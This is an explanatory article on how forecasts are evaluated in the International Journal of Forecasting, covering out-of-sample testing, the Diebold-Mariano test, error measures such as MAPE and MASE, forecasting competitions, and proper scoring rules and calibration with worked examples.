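# Forecast evaluation in the International Journal of Forecasting: accuracy measures, scoring rules and calibration

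## The journal and the basic rules for testing a forecast

Forecast evaluation means comparing forecasts with what later happened, to measure their accuracy and to choose between the methods, models or experts behind them. Economists, meteorologists, retailers and epidemiologists all need it, and they have long disagreed about how to do it. Much of the disagreement has taken place in the *International Journal of Forecasting* (IJF), the main academic journal on the subject. The IJF has appeared since 1985, according to the index EconPapers, and Elsevier publishes it four times a year. It is the official journal of the International Institute of Forecasters, which wants it to bridge theory and practice and lists the evaluation of forecasting methods among its topics.

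### What the journal asks of authors

The early editors worried about how research goes wrong. In *Publishing Standards for Research in Forecasting*, Armstrong, Dagum and colleagues (1986) encouraged authors to disclose their data and methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. They also offered to publish replications of important studies, and cited a review of advertising research in which 40% of 30 replications conflicted with the original results. The criteria on their rating sheet for referees included whether the author had compared two or more reasonable hypotheses and whether the results could have turned out otherwise. Authors could also request a two-stage review, in which the referee rated the topic and methods and wrote down a prediction of the outcome before opening the envelope with the manuscript.

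For years the journal only requested code and data, but since July 2023 it has required them unless authors give the Editor-in-Chief an acceptable reason for withholding them. The International Institute of Forecasters expects more than 90% of papers to comply. The Editor-in-Chief also oversees a reproducibility check before final acceptance. A paper may pass, go back to its authors over minor deviations, or fail, in which case the journal cannot accept it. In November 2024, for instance, the Editor-in-Chief reproduced the numerical results of Coroneo and Iacone's *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2025). The check shows that the code produces the printed numbers. Most of the rules below address whether the comparison behind those numbers was fair, which the check does not test.

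### Forecasts, errors and the naive benchmark

A shop might want to forecast next week's sales of a product. A point forecast gives a single number, say 26 units. An interval forecast gives a range and the probability that sales will fall inside it, such as 22 to 30 units with a probability of 80%. A quantile forecast gives the level that sales will stay below with a stated probability, so the 90% quantile might be 30 units. A forecast can also be a full distribution, which gives a probability for every possible level of sales, or the probability of one event, such as a 25% chance of selling more than 28 units. The rules for a fair test are much the same for all of these, and are easiest to see with point forecasts.

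Suppose that sales over eight weeks were 20, 24, 22, 26, 25, 29, 27 and 31, and that a forecaster predicts the last three weeks at the end of week 5. Week 5 is the forecast origin, the last week with data available to the forecaster. The horizon is the time from the origin to the week being forecast, so it is one week for week 6 and three weeks for week 8. The naive forecast repeats the last observed value, so it is 25 for each of the three remaining weeks. The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast, which gives errors of 4, 2 and 6. A positive error means the forecast was too low.

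The naive forecast is the usual benchmark because it takes almost no effort to produce. A complicated method that cannot beat it is hard to justify, yet researchers often skip such comparisons. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, coded 105 empirical papers from the IJF and the *Journal of Forecasting* and found that 58% examined alternative methods. That was a better record than in marketing, where fewer than 15% of papers in five leading journals examined reasonable alternative hypotheses.

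Evaluators may also have to choose which figure to treat as the "actual value", because statistical offices revise their data. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, compared a no-change forecast of US output growth over 1985–2007 with the current-quarter forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs. The survey's root mean squared error was 32% smaller than the no-change forecast's when measured against the first published growth figures, but 22% smaller when measured against the figures available a quarter later.

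Testing on one series cannot show which method works best in general. The M competitions, public contests begun by Spyros Makridakis, therefore test many methods on many series. *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983) describes the first, which compared 21 methods, generally on 1,001 series, and published its results in 1982. The organisers announced the second in the IJF and ran it in real time, according to MOFC's *M2 competition* page. The fourth compared 60 methods on 100,000 series, as *The M4 Forecasting Competition* (Brundage, 2019) reports. M5 dealt with retail sales and M6 with financial markets. In *A brief history of forecasting competitions*, Hyndman (2020) recalls how controversial such contests were at first. Elsewhere Hyndman credits them with turning attention to which models forecast well and away from the models'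 mathematical properties.

The contests also made the choice of error measure matter. To name a winner, the organisers had to reduce errors in units, dollars and tonnes to one number. If they had averaged the raw errors, the few series with the largest values would have decided the result. Any rescaling gives some series more weight than others, so the ranking can depend on the formula. The organisers changed the formula from contest to contest.

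### Testing on data the method has not seen

A method can look very accurate on the data used to build it, because a model with enough adjustable terms will reproduce the past almost perfectly, including random variation that will not recur. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), writing in the *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics*, trace the main advantage of out-of-sample tests to this problem of over-fitting. Complex models fit a given data set better than simple ones, but tend to do worse on new data unless they are actually better models. The remedy is to build the method on part of the data and score it on the rest.

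Tashman (2000), in the IJF, observed that researchers had paid attention to choosing series and error measures but had not formally analysed how to set up the test on held-back data. This made accuracy studies hard to replicate and compare. The main choice is between a fixed and a rolling forecast origin.

With a fixed origin, the shop's forecaster stops at week 5 and forecasts the last three weeks, which gives three errors, one at each horizon. With a rolling origin, the forecaster then moves to week 6 and forecasts weeks 7 and 8, then moves to week 7 and forecasts week 8. The naive errors are now 4, −2 and 4 at one week ahead, 2 and 2 at two weeks, and 6 at three weeks. The same three held-back weeks have produced six errors, and the result depends less on one odd week at the origin. According to a guide hosted by the R statistical software project, an outlier or a sudden shift in level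 can let a poor model beat a better one when the test uses only a single origin.

Tashman recommended rolling origins for individual series, along with using several test periods and re-estimating the method at each new origin. Re-estimation can change the test results considerably. For example, a method that forecasts the average of all past sales gives 23.4 at week 5. If the forecaster never recomputes the average, the next three one-week errors are 5.6, 3.6 and 7.6. Recomputing it every week, as a sensible shop would, reduces the last two errors to 2.7 and 6.3.

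Choosing where to split the data is still difficult, because a later split gives the method more data but leaves fewer errors to judge it by. To avoid this trade-off, Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2015) proposed in the IJF that forecasting begin as early as possible, with each error weighted by how uncertain the model's estimates were at the time. A researcher who is free to choose the split after seeing the results can also pick one that makes the method look better.

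Most out-of-sample tests are pseudo-out-of-sample, meaning that the researcher already has the whole series but treats the end of it as unknown. The researcher can therefore try twenty models on the same held-back data and report only the best. In the IJF paper *In-sample tests of predictability are superior to pseudo-out-of-sample tests*, Hunt (2022) argues instead for using all the data and explicitly correcting for the number of models tried. The correction is a Bonferroni adjustment, which divides the permitted rate of false alarms by that number. Twenty independent tests of useless models, each at the 5% level, have a 64% chance of producing at least one false discovery. If each test has to pass at the 0.25% level, the chance falls to about 5%. Hunt finds that in-sample tests with this adjustment keep the overall rate of false discoveries stable, unlike the usual pseudo-out-of-sample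 tests, and detect true predictability more often.

Before Hunt, Inoue and Kilian (2005), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, examined the familiar pattern of relationships that are significant in-sample but vanish out-of-sample. Many economists read this as proof that the in-sample finding was spurious. Inoue and Kilian concluded that neither data mining nor unmodelled structural change was a plausible explanation of the pattern.

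The dissent is strong on whether one variable helps to predict another at all, but weaker on whose forecasts to use next year. The adjustment requires an honest count of the models tried, which a reader can seldom check. Surveys and expert judgements often come with no fitted model to test in-sample. For these, and for contests run in real time like M2, the natural evidence is a record of forecasts against later outcomes, and the charge of pretending not to know the outcomes does not apply.

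### Telling a real difference from luck

A method may beat the naive forecast on average over a test period only because of a few lucky weeks. The standard check is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. It does not require knowing how the forecasts were made, so it can compare a model with a survey whose respondents never explained their reasoning.

The researcher begins by choosing a loss, such as the squared error, and computes for each period the loss of one forecast minus the loss of the other. If the two are equally accurate, these differences should average zero in the long run. The test statistic is the observed average divided by its standard error:

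DM = d̄ / √(V / T)

Here d̄ is the mean difference, T the number of periods and V the "long-run variance", which allows for correlation over time. The allowance is necessary because forecasts with long horizons overlap. Two-week forecasts made in neighbouring weeks both miss a surprise that arrives after the second one, so their errors tend to move together, and ten such errors hold less information than ten independent ones. For a horizon of h periods, Diebold and Mariano took the ordinary variance γ₀ and added twice the autocovariances (the covariances of the series with its own past values) up to lag h − 1:

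V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)

In an invented example with a two-week horizon, the naive forecast's squared error minus the new method's is 4, 3, 1, −1, 0, 2, 5, 4, 1 and 1 over ten weeks. These differences have a mean of 2, a variance of 3.4 and a lag-one autocovariance of 1.5. So V is 3.4 + 2 × 1.5 = 6.4, the standard error is √(6.4 / 10) = 0.8, and DM is 2 / 0.8 = 2.5. That exceeds 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. Ignoring the autocorrelation would have raised the statistic to 3.4.

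In samples this small the test finds differences too readily. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, published a correction in the IJF that researchers now apply routinely. It multiplies the statistic by

√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T]

and takes the threshold from Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal curve. In the example the multiplier is 0.85, the statistic drops to 2.12 and the threshold rises to 2.26. The new method's advantage is no longer significant.

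Even with the correction, the formula for V can give a negative variance, and the test statistic then cannot be computed. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated forecasts six steps ahead and obtained negative values about 20% of the time with 16 observations and over 40% with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative value as zero, which makes any difference, however small, significant.

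Newer versions of the test use variance estimates that cannot be negative, and they raise the significance threshold to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. Shin and Schor show that the choice of version can change the conclusion. They compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a no-change forecast of US growth over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original statistic was 2.79 and the corrected one 2.76, both significant. All four newer versions gave insignificant results, including one with a statistic of 2.26 against a threshold of about 2.64. Shin and Schor advise trusting the newer versions when they disagree with the older ones. The insignificant results are weak evidence that the survey was useless, since 40 quarters may be too few to tell. Over the 90 quarters to the end of 2007, the survey's advantage over the no-change forecast was significant at every horizon,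 although this was judged by the older thresholds.

Even the newer versions assume that the correlation between loss differences fades fairly quickly. Coroneo and Iacone examined what happens when it does not. They simulated a quantity with a constant part and a slowly varying part. One forecaster knew the constant part and the other knew the varying part. By adjusting the size of the constant, they made the two forecasts equally accurate or made one truly better. The table gives the share of 10,000 simulated comparisons, each with 50 observations, in which the difference was significant at the 5% level. Persistence is how much of the varying part carries over from one period to the next.

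| Persistence | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts equally accurate | 5.2% | 5.6% | 11.8% | 22.9% | 71.0% |
| One forecast truly better | 81.7% | 48.2% | 8.5% | 15.7% | 70.6% |

The upper row, where there is no real difference, should stay at 5%, and the lower row, where there is one, should be high. At a persistence of 0.8, the test finds a significant difference less often when one exists than when none does. At 0.99 the two rates are practically equal, so a significant result gives no information about whether the difference is real. These figures already use the more careful thresholds.

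Naive benchmarks are especially likely to miss in the same direction for many periods in a row, which leaves a test of equal accuracy with fewer independent trials. Coroneo and Iacone compared a simple model of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2% over the 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. One quarter ahead, the model's mean squared error was 0.135 and the benchmark's was 1.418. Yet the difference was significant at the 5% level in only one of the three versions of the test that they neither discarded nor flagged for caution. Two quarters ahead, it was significant in none of them, although the benchmark's mean squared error was still four times the model's. Inflation had stayed below 2% for long stretches, so the benchmark was repeatedly too high, and the 44 quarters amounted to far fewer independent trials.

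Coroneo and Iacone call this feature of the test perverse because a poor benchmark with persistent errors can be statistically harder to beat than a rival nearly as good as the method being tested. They would still use the test, but only after checking how strongly the loss differences depend on their own past values.

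## Measuring the error of single-number forecasts: MAPE, MASE and their critics

The simplest loss for a point forecast is the absolute error, which is the size of the error ignoring its sign. In the shop example, the naive forecast of 25 missed the last three weeks by 4, 2 and 6 units, so its mean absolute error (MAE) is 4 units. Averaging the squared errors instead gives the mean squared error (MSE), which gives large misses more weight. Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is in the same units as sales.

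These measures work well for one product. Averaging over series in different units requires a common scale, and the main rival measures differ in what they divide by. With y for the actual value, f for the forecast and e = y − f for the error, they are:

MAE = average of |e|

MAPE = average of 100 × |e| / |y|

sMAPE = average of 100 × |e| / ((y + f) / 2)

Relative absolute error = |e| / |b|, where b is the naive forecast's error for the same period

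MASE = average of |e| / Q, where Q is the MAE of one-step naive forecasts on the fitting data

In the shop's first five weeks, sales changed by 4, 2, 4 and 1 units from week to week, so Q is 11/4 = 2.75. The table compares the naive forecast with the average of past sales over the three held-back weeks. The relative errors are combined with a geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three ratios.

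| Forecast | MAE | MAPE | sMAPE | Relative error | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (25) | 4.0 | 13.5% | 14.6% | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Average of past sales (23.4) | 5.6 | 19.1% | 21.2% | 1.47 | 2.04 |

The naive forecast ranks first on all five measures here. Its MASE is 1.45 rather than 1 because Q reflects changes over one week, while the forecasts run up to three weeks ahead. A method with a MASE above 1 can therefore still be more accurate than the naive forecast.

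### How percentage errors fail

MAPE is easy to explain to a manager, and most textbooks recommended it. But it is undefined when an actual value is zero and erratic when one is small. If a shop sells one unit and the forecast was 10, the error is 900%, although the shop is left with only nine extra units. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) criticizes machine learning papers that still treat MAPE as a generic error measure and apply it to series where it is clearly inadequate.

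MAPE also favours low forecasts. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) pointed out in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* that a sales forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be wrong by any percentage. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, repeat an example from Kolassa and Schütz in which sales are equally likely to take any value between 10 and 50. The natural forecast is 30, with an expected MAE of 10 units. A forecast of 22 has a higher expected MAE, 11.6 units, but a lower expected MAPE, 38% compared with 44%.

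Makridakis proposed a "symmetric" version of MAPE, sMAPE, in 1993 as a remedy. *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* (Goodwin and Lawton, IJF, 1999) showed that sMAPE treats positive and negative errors very differently. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 150 and 50 both have a percentage error of 50%. sMAPE divides the error by the average of the actual value and the forecast, which is 125 for the high forecast and 75 for the low one, so the scores are 40% and 66.7%. The measure is symmetric only in that swapping the actual value and the forecast leaves the score unchanged.

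Zeros remain a problem too, because when actual sales are zero, every positive forecast scores 200%, whether it is 1 unit or 1,000. The version used in the third M competition, M3, did not take absolute values in the divisor. The organisers said it ranged from −200 to 200, but Hyndman's blog post *Errors on percentage errors* shows that it has no limit in either direction. For example, an actual value of 1 and a forecast of −3 give −400%.

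### Relative errors and the debate of 1992

Arnold Zellner argued that a Bayesian method had been the most accurate in the first M competition because it had the lowest root mean squared error (RMSE). Chris Chatfield then re-examined the data and found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings, as Armstrong and Collopy recount.

They proposed the relative absolute error, which divides a model's absolute error by that of a naive forecast. If the actual value is 115, a model that forecasts 120 has an error of 5 and a naive forecast of 105 has an error of 10, so the ratio is 0.5. Dividing by the naive error removes the units and adjusts for periods that every forecaster would have found hard to predict.

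Armstrong and Collopy (1992) took 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the M competition, divided each group into five subsamples and ranked forecasting methods separately in each. A reliable measure should produce similar rankings across subsamples. The average correlation between rankings was only 0.20 for RMSE, against 0.50 for MAPE, 0.53 for the geometric mean of relative absolute errors and 0.58 for their median. For annual forecasts one year ahead, an evaluator using RMSE would have needed about 170 series to match the reliability of the geometric mean on 18.

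Armstrong and Collopy recommended the geometric mean of relative absolute errors for tuning a model and the median of these errors for choosing between methods on a few series. With many series, they preferred the median absolute percentage error. Robert Fildes, in another IJF paper of 1992, recommended a ratio of geometric root mean squared errors. When averaged over series, this gives the same result as the geometric mean of relative absolute errors, because the squares and square roots cancel.

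The journal printed commentaries on both papers. One commentator, Dennis Ahlburg, had examined 17 papers on population forecasting and found that none justified its choice of error measure. Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy objected to the search for a best measure, which they called "doomed to failure", and wanted evaluators to study the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes. In their reply, *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures*, Armstrong and Collopy (1992) doubted that more information would improve decisions. They argued that people given many measures may pick the ones that support what they already believe, and noted that the organisers of the M competition had used different measures to defend their positions. They advised choosing a measure in advance and justifying it.

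Armstrong and Collopy acknowledged a less obvious weakness of relative errors, which is that cutting an error from 10 to 5 counts as much as cutting one from 40 to 20, although the second reduction is four times as large. A method can therefore score well if it is almost exactly right on some occasions, even if it is badly wrong on others. Davydenko and Fildes simulated two methods whose errors had the same variance, one of which made more very small and very large errors. The two methods had equal RMSE, but the geometric mean of the relative errors was 0.69, which made the more erratic method look much better.

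### Hyndman and Koehler's scaled error

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, rejected the measures used in the M and M3 competitions and the alternatives proposed in 1992. They tested these measures on three real series: one from M3, the monthly returns on Walt Disney shares, and the monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers. Percentage errors are undefined for the returns and the sales because both series include zeros, and some of the returns are also negative. The M3 series contains consecutive equal values. When a value repeats, the naive forecast has no error, so calculating a relative error requires dividing by zero.

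Medians and geometric means do not remove the problem if enough of the ratios are infinite or undefined. Hyndman and Koehler stressed that their series were not unusual, since zeros are common in the demand for slow-moving products and repeated values are common in almost every kind of series. They also left out rankings and the percentage of times a method beats a benchmark, because neither measures the size of the errors.

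MASE avoids these failures by dividing all the errors for a series by the same number, Q, which is zero only if the fitting data never change. On the M3 data, a MASE of 2 meant that a method's errors were on average about twice as large as the naive method's one-step errors in the fitting period. Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE as the standard measure of forecast accuracy.

### Why the measure must be known in advance

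MASE also has a limitation, which matters most for slow-moving products like the lubricant. In an invented example, a product sells 22 units over the 24 months used for fitting, or 0.92 a month. The absolute month-to-month changes add up to 38, so their average, Q, is 38/23 = 1.65. In the following year, which is held out, the product sells nothing in eight months, one unit in each of three months and three units in the remaining month.

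Suppose one forecaster predicts zero every month and another predicts the fitting-period mean of 0.92. The zero forecast's absolute errors add up to 6, so its MAE is 0.50 and its MASE is 0.50/1.65 = 0.30. The mean forecast is off by 0.92 in eight months, by 0.08 in three and by 2.08 in one, so its MAE is 0.81 and its MASE is 0.49. But the mean forecast does better on squared error, with an MSE of 0.92 compared with 1.00 for the zero forecast.

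The forecast of zero sales in every month therefore has the lower MASE, because MASE uses absolute errors. Slightly raising a forecast increases the absolute error in months with sales below the forecast and reduces the error in months with sales above it. The total is lowest at the median, where as many months fall on one side as on the other, and the median of the held-out year is zero. Squared error is lowest at the mean. MAPE gives the most weight to errors in months with low sales, so the best forecast on MAPE is below the median.

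Stephan Kolassa discussed how the choice of error measure changes the best point forecast in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), an invited IJF commentary on the M4 competition. He gave an example in a later commentary, *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022). For a skewed demand distribution with a mean of 2 units, the best point forecast is 2 under squared error, 1.678 under absolute error and 0.693 under MAPE. All three forecasts come from the same distribution, so a forecaster needs to know the measure to choose which one to submit.

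The choice also affects whether forecasts add up. If two products independently have this demand, the best MAPE forecast for their combined sales is 2.674, almost twice the sum of the two separate forecasts, 1.386. With squared error the best forecasts add up, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.

Tilmann Gneiting had reached the general conclusion outside the IJF in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), which warns of "grossly misguided inferences" when the error measure does not match the forecasting task and asks evaluators to specify the measure beforehand. Some forecasters accept the need for this match when fitting a model but treat evaluation as separate. *Are you sure you’re precise?* (2019), a blog post on point forecasts, argues instead that choosing the method with the lowest MAE also means choosing forecasts close to the median.

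*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* compared the common measures in a large empirical study and found only small differences, on average, in how they ranked methods. Armstrong and Collopy's results were similar once they had enough data. The average correlation between the rankings from different measures was 0.34 with 18 annual series and 0.68 with 90. These averages over many varied series offer some reassurance to a contest organiser but little help to someone stocking lubricant, because the mean and the median differ most, in relative terms, when demand has many zeros.

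For products with intermittent demand, *Mean-based error measures for intermittent demand forecasting* argues that almost all known measures rank forecasters wrongly, and proposes comparing forecasts with the mean of the process that generates demand. Researchers know this mean in a simulation, but a shop would have to estimate it, and a poor estimate could bias the comparison.

### Averaging over many series

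Davydenko and Fildes objected instead to how MASE combines series. Suppose a method halves the naive forecast's MAE on one series and doubles it on another of the same length. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their arithmetic average is 1.25, which suggests that the naive forecast is better. Their geometric mean, √(0.5 × 2), is 1. Davydenko and Fildes showed that MASE is such an arithmetic average, weighted by the number of forecasts in each series, and concluded that it overrates the naive forecast. The average can also be unstable, because a short series may happen to have a very small naive MAE and therefore a very large ratio.

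They recommended a weighted geometric mean of the MAE ratios, which they called the average relative MAE:

AvgRelMAE = (r₁ⁿ¹ × r₂ⁿ² × … )^(1 / (n₁ + n₂ + …))

Here, for each series, r is the method's MAE divided by the benchmark's and n is the number of forecasts. They used this measure to test whether staff adjustments improved a European manufacturer's software forecasts. The data covered 412 household and personal care products, and staff had adjusted 4,779 of the 6,882 monthly forecasts.

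| Measure | Software forecast | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| Median absolute percentage error | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The staff's adjustments made the forecasts worse according to MAPE but better according to the other three measures. The results differ because upward adjustments tended to do the most harm in months when demand turned out low, which is when MAPE magnifies errors. For upward adjustments alone, MAPE rose from 38.9% to 61.5%, although accuracy improved by 4% as measured by AvgRelMAE.

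The results are more damaging to MAPE than to MASE, which agreed with AvgRelMAE on the overall direction. MASE missed only the small gain from upward adjustments, giving 0.97 both before and after. Whether the criticism of bias holds also depends on how errors affect the company. If a 10-unit error doubles on one product and halves on another, the first error grows by 10 units and the second shrinks by 5, so an arithmetic average that comes out worse may describe the company's position correctly.

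A stronger reason to use the geometric mean is that its ranking of methods doesn't depend on the benchmark. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, note that arithmetic averages of ratios can reverse a ranking when the evaluator switches benchmarks. In the example with 0.5 and 2, the arithmetic mean makes whichever method isn't the benchmark look 25% worse.

Franses (2015) defended MASE on statistical grounds in the IJF paper *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*. The Diebold-Mariano test assumes that the loss has a finite mean and variance. MASE preserves these properties because it divides every error in a series by the same constant, but dividing by an actual value or a naive error that can come arbitrarily close to zero does not. In 10,000 simulations, the test statistic followed the expected normal curve for squared, absolute and scaled errors, but was far from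 it for MAPE, sMAPE and relative errors.

The simulated data fluctuated around zero, which is the worst case for a percentage error, so the result is less relevant to products that always sell in the hundreds. It also does not address Davydenko and Fildes's criticism, which concerns averaging MASE over series with different scaling constants. On a single series, the constant cancels, so MASE and MAE give exactly the same test statistic.

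### The measures in contests and current benchmarks

MAPE was the main measure in the first M competition, and M3 used sMAPE along with median relative errors. M4 combined sMAPE and MASE, the measures on the two sides of the dispute, in an "overall weighted average". The organisers divided a method's sMAPE and MASE by those of a seasonally adjusted naive forecast, then averaged the two ratios. A method with 90% of the benchmark's sMAPE and 80% of its MASE would score 0.85.

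Kolassa's argument applies to this compromise. The best forecast for sMAPE is generally not the best for MASE, and entrants could submit only one number for each period. The combined score is lowest at some value between the two that has no simple meaning for a user. *The M4 Competition*, the organisers' summary of the results, still uses sMAPE alone to report a lead of close to 10% for its most surprising entry, a hybrid of statistical and machine-learning methods.

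The M5 contest, described in *M5 accuracy competition* (2020), focused on retail series with many days of zero sales. Absolute errors would have rewarded forecasts near zero, but the organisers wanted forecasts of average demand. They therefore switched from absolute errors to the root mean squared scaled error, a variant of MASE that squares both the forecast errors and the errors used to scale them, then takes the square root of the result. They weighted each series by the value of its sales.

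Even with a suitable measure, the winners' lead was hard to interpret. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, noted that only 7.5% of teams beat the best of the organisers' benchmarks, a simple exponential smoothing method that averages past sales with more weight on recent ones. The winning entry had a lower squared error than this benchmark on only 58.5% of series. Kolassa also doubted that small gains in accuracy save retailers much. If a shop with no stock sells 3 units a week, a forecast of 4 is more accurate than a forecast of 6, but if the product comes in packs of 8, the shop orders one pack either way. At one European retailer, only 168 of 929 products could be ordered singly.

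MASE has become a standard measure for pretrained time-series models, which are large neural networks that forecast series they were not trained on. Two public benchmarks for these models, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, divide a model's MASE on each data set by that of a seasonal naive forecast, then take the geometric mean of the ratios. This method keeps Hyndman and Koehler's scaling but uses the kind of averaging that Davydenko and Fildes wanted.

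In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) also used MASE as their main measure when they tested Google's TimesFM-3 on 7,200 simulated series. For seasonal monthly data, they based MASE's scale on changes from the same month a year earlier, so 24 months of history gave only 12 differences to average. In one of their seasonal processes, the scale then varied by about 33% from one simulated series to the next, compared with 9% when they had 200 months. They warn that the level of MASE is imprecise in such cases, and base their conclusions on comparisons between methods on the same series, where the scale is shared.

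## Scoring probability forecasts: proper scoring rules and calibration

The best point forecast under a given measure is a particular number, such as the mean or the median. When a forecaster states a probability, the evaluator usually wants to know what the forecaster believes, so an honest report should get the best expected score, but some plausible formulas give a better one to a dishonest report.

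Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, and the outcome counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. An obvious score is the absolute difference between outcome and forecast, with lower scores being better. If the forecaster reports a probability of x, the expected score is

0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x = 0.7 − 0.4x

An honest report of 70% has an expected score of 0.42, but a report of 100% has 0.30, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain. The Brier score squares the difference, which changes the expected score to

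0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x² = (x − 0.7)² + 0.21

The squared term on the right is zero only when x is 0.7, so the honest forecast now has the best expected score, 0.21. A forecast of 1 again has an expected score of 0.30. The two rules reward different forecasts because the median minimises expected absolute error, while the mean minimises expected squared error. For an outcome that is 1 with a probability of 70% and 0 otherwise, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.7.

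A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The absolute difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, is improper. The share of wrong yes-or-no calls, counting any forecast above 50% as a yes, is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% always get the same score.

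The general theory of proper scoring rules comes from outside the IJF. Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, showed that these rules correspond to convex functions. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces narrower versions of this result to McCarthy in 1956 and to Hendrickson and Buehler in 1971.

For a single event, a proper score can be built from a convex curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 and its tangent at the forecast. The score is the gap between the curve and the tangent, measured at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it does not. If the curve is t², this gap is the Brier score. The expected score is lowest when the tangent is as high as possible at the probability the forecaster believes. Tangents never rise above a convex curve, so the forecaster does best by reporting that probability, which makes the tangent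 touch the curve there.

### The log score and confident mistakes

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event forecast at 99% does not happen, the Brier score is 0.980 and the log score is 4.6. If the forecast was 99.99%, the Brier score is almost the same, at 0.9998, but the log score doubles to 9.2. If the forecast was 100%, the log score is infinite, and that one forecast makes the forecaster's average infinite too.

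Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, which the IJF published in 2024, compared forecasts of whether a solar flare would occur the next day. For the stronger class of flares, which occurred on 3.5% of days, one of the 17 forecasts gave only probabilities of 0% or 100%. It had by far the best Brier score but an infinite log score.

The economist Reinhard Selten, quoted by Dimitriadis and colleagues, called the value judgment behind the log score "unacceptable" because it treats giving zero probability to something extremely improbable as unforgivable. The case for the log score is that 99% and 99.99% are very different forecasts, since the first allows for one failure in 100 cases and the second for one in 10,000, a difference that matters to an insurer. An evaluator who chooses the log score has to accept that a single event can determine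 which forecaster scores best.

### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Anna forecasts 30% every day, so she is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Ben forecasts 60% on 40 days, of which 24 are wet, and 10% on the other 60, of which six are wet. He is also calibrated, but his forecasts are sharper, meaning closer on average to 0% or 100%. His Brier score is 0.15 and Anna's is 0.21, where lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of probabilistic forecasting as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

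Cara picks out the same 40 days as Ben but says 80% instead of 60%. Her forecasts are sharper than his and her score is worse, at 0.166. A formula that goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973 shows why:

mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty, here 0.21, is the score of a forecast that always states the event's overall frequency. Discrimination is how much better than this the forecasts score after each stated probability is replaced by the frequency with which the event actually followed it. It is 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06 for both Ben and Cara. Miscalibration is how much worse the original forecasts score than the corrected ones, and it is zero for Ben and 0.016 for Cara. Cara's score is therefore 0.016 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.166.

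Forecasters use many different probabilities, so evaluators traditionally grouped similar ones into bins. The results depend on how the bins are chosen, and Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a warning that this choice "enables the analyst to fudge results". Their own method doesn't require the analyst to choose bins. It sorts the forecasts from low to high and merges neighbouring groups if the event happened less often after the higher forecasts. Each merged group gets its combined frequency, and the merging continues until the frequency never falls as the forecast rises.

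The table applies this to four forecasts of the more common class of flares on 577 days in 2016 and 2017. Uncertainty is 0.211 for all of them.

| Source of forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weather agency (NOAA) | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.449 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.515 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | infinite |
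| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.587 |

The Dublin forecast has the worst Brier score, but much of its error comes from miscalibration, which a user can correct. After correction it would score 0.159, better than the Korean forecast's 0.176. These corrected scores are somewhat optimistic, because the same outcomes are used to make the correction and to score it.

The constant forecast is a useful benchmark that experts don't always beat. Dimitriadis and colleagues also examined recession probabilities from the Survey of Professional Forecasters over 61 quarters. At a horizon of two quarters, the respondents' average forecast had a Brier score of 0.144, compared with 0.177 for a constant forecast. One of the most frequent respondents scored 0.207. At four quarters, even the average forecast only matched the constant one. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts,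 because the constant was the recession frequency over the test period, which nobody knew in advance.

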